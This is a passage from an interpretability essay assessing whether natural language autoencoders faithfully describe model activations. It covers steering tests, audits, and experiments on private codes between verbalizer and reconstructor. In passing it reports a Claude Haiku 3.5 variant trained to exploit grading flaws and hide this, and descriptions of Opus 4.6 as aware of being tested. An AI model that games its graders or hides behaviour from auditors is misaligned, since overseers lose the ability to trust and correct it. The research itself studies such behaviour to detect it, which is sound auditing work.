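where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

The edit may have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, without mentioning odd numbers, and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. But the setup was fragile, and the behaviour didn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

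Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if it had been told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. They think the experiment shows that the state influences the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards, since it could equally represent the instructions, for instance.

This seems right, but the experiment is still evidence that the NLA used "reward" in its ordinary English sense. The subject model was not part of the joint training, and it responded to the edited vector as the English words would suggest. If the NLA had been using "reward" as an arbitrary sign for something else, there would be no reason to expect odd numbers after changing it to "penalty".

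The audits are stronger evidence that a description can be right about the model, because in one case the descriptions led to a correct prediction about something outside the NLA. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

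In another audit, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in how its answers were graded, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The verbalizer had started as a copy of this model, so its explanations may have come from its own weights instead of the activation. But the activation seems to matter, because NLAs trained on a later layer also started from the model's weights, and their explanations didn't mention the grading flaws as such.

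Some claims can't be checked this way. The NLA often described Opus 4.6 as aware that it was being tested, and these descriptions became less frequent, or at least no more frequent, when researchers made the tests more realistic. But as Šekrst and Geld note, a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looks would show the same pattern.

Šekrst and Geld propose making the edit experiment routine. A researcher would edit the clause describing what an activation does, then compare the vectors rebuilt from the original and edited explanations. If the vectors are the same, the reconstruction score does not support the clause. If they differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and check whether its behavior matches the clause.

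### Arbitrary codes

Joint training could also lead to a private code, in which the verbalizer uses words in a way that only its own reconstructor can decode. In some of Anthropic's early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

A code can look like ordinary English. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on made-up stories whose facts were known exactly. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the NLA described her as being at a market with a mirror and then painting. This description still scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect reconstruction. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another false word lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing the true name "Mia" lowered it by 0.01. "Paint" mattered even more, although the activation came from a point before the story had mentioned any activity. The reconstructor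 was using these words as signals, regardless of their English meaning.

Such codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard runs. To test whether they were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on that verbalizer's output. In the parts of the description that contained codes, the share of words that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True words kept their effect, so a generally weaker reconstructor doesn't explain the drop.

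The released NLAs show little sign of private wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. Dingeto found that a paraphrase kept 89% of the released Qwen NLA's reconstruction score, while masking the content words left only 4%. In Denamganaï's test, a rewrite by another model did 2.1% as much damage as substituting a description of a different conversation. The rewriter was also a Qwen model, so that result is a little less independent.

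The warm start alone can't explain the difference, because Dingeto's NLAs had one too. A more likely reason is that the toy stories used only 12 places and 12 objects, so it was easy to give "market" a new meaning. A verbalizer copied from a large model would have to overcome much more knowledge of ordinary English to give words new meanings, and the penalty on changes in its style also discourages this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still expect enough training to produce a hidden code.

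Paraphrasing can detect a code that depends on the choice of words but may miss one that depends on their meaning. If "market" stands for "forest", a paraphrase might use "bazaar", and the reconstructor could still interpret it as "forest". The regular falsehoods suggested as an explanation for the false-start NLA would survive paraphrasing for the same reason.

### Expected codes and the unfamiliar reader

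A shared code can also depend on ordinary expectations. For a text about Korean historical records, one of Anthropic's NLAs produced an explanation with the false claim that the text mentioned *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a famous set of royal annals. Anyone who knows the title would infer that the text is about Korean history, so the claim still helps the reconstructor. In Anthropic's tests, removing false claims that were related to the text generally hurt reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones, although the trend was noisy.

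*Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, a report on a similar method that Chalnev developed independently, describes the same tendency. The method's outputs were often plausible, but they were usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation.

An unfamiliar reader is a model that had no part in training the explainer. For an NLA, it could be a separately trained reconstructor, as in Dingeto's test, or a model that answers questions from the description alone, as in Lek and colleagues' evaluation. For feature labels, it would be a simulator whose scores never influenced the explainer. If the explainer's descriptions score much lower with the new reader, but a description known to be correct still scores well, the explainer and its original reader probably relied on an arbitrary code.

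This test would not catch an expected code, because a new reader trained on human text would also connect *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* with Korean history. Only checking the source text would show that the claim is false. Similarly, a new simulator would reveal that the label "technical terms" was a code for brackets and semicolons, but the label "the word 'stop'" would still score well for the "don't stop" neuron on the usual texts.
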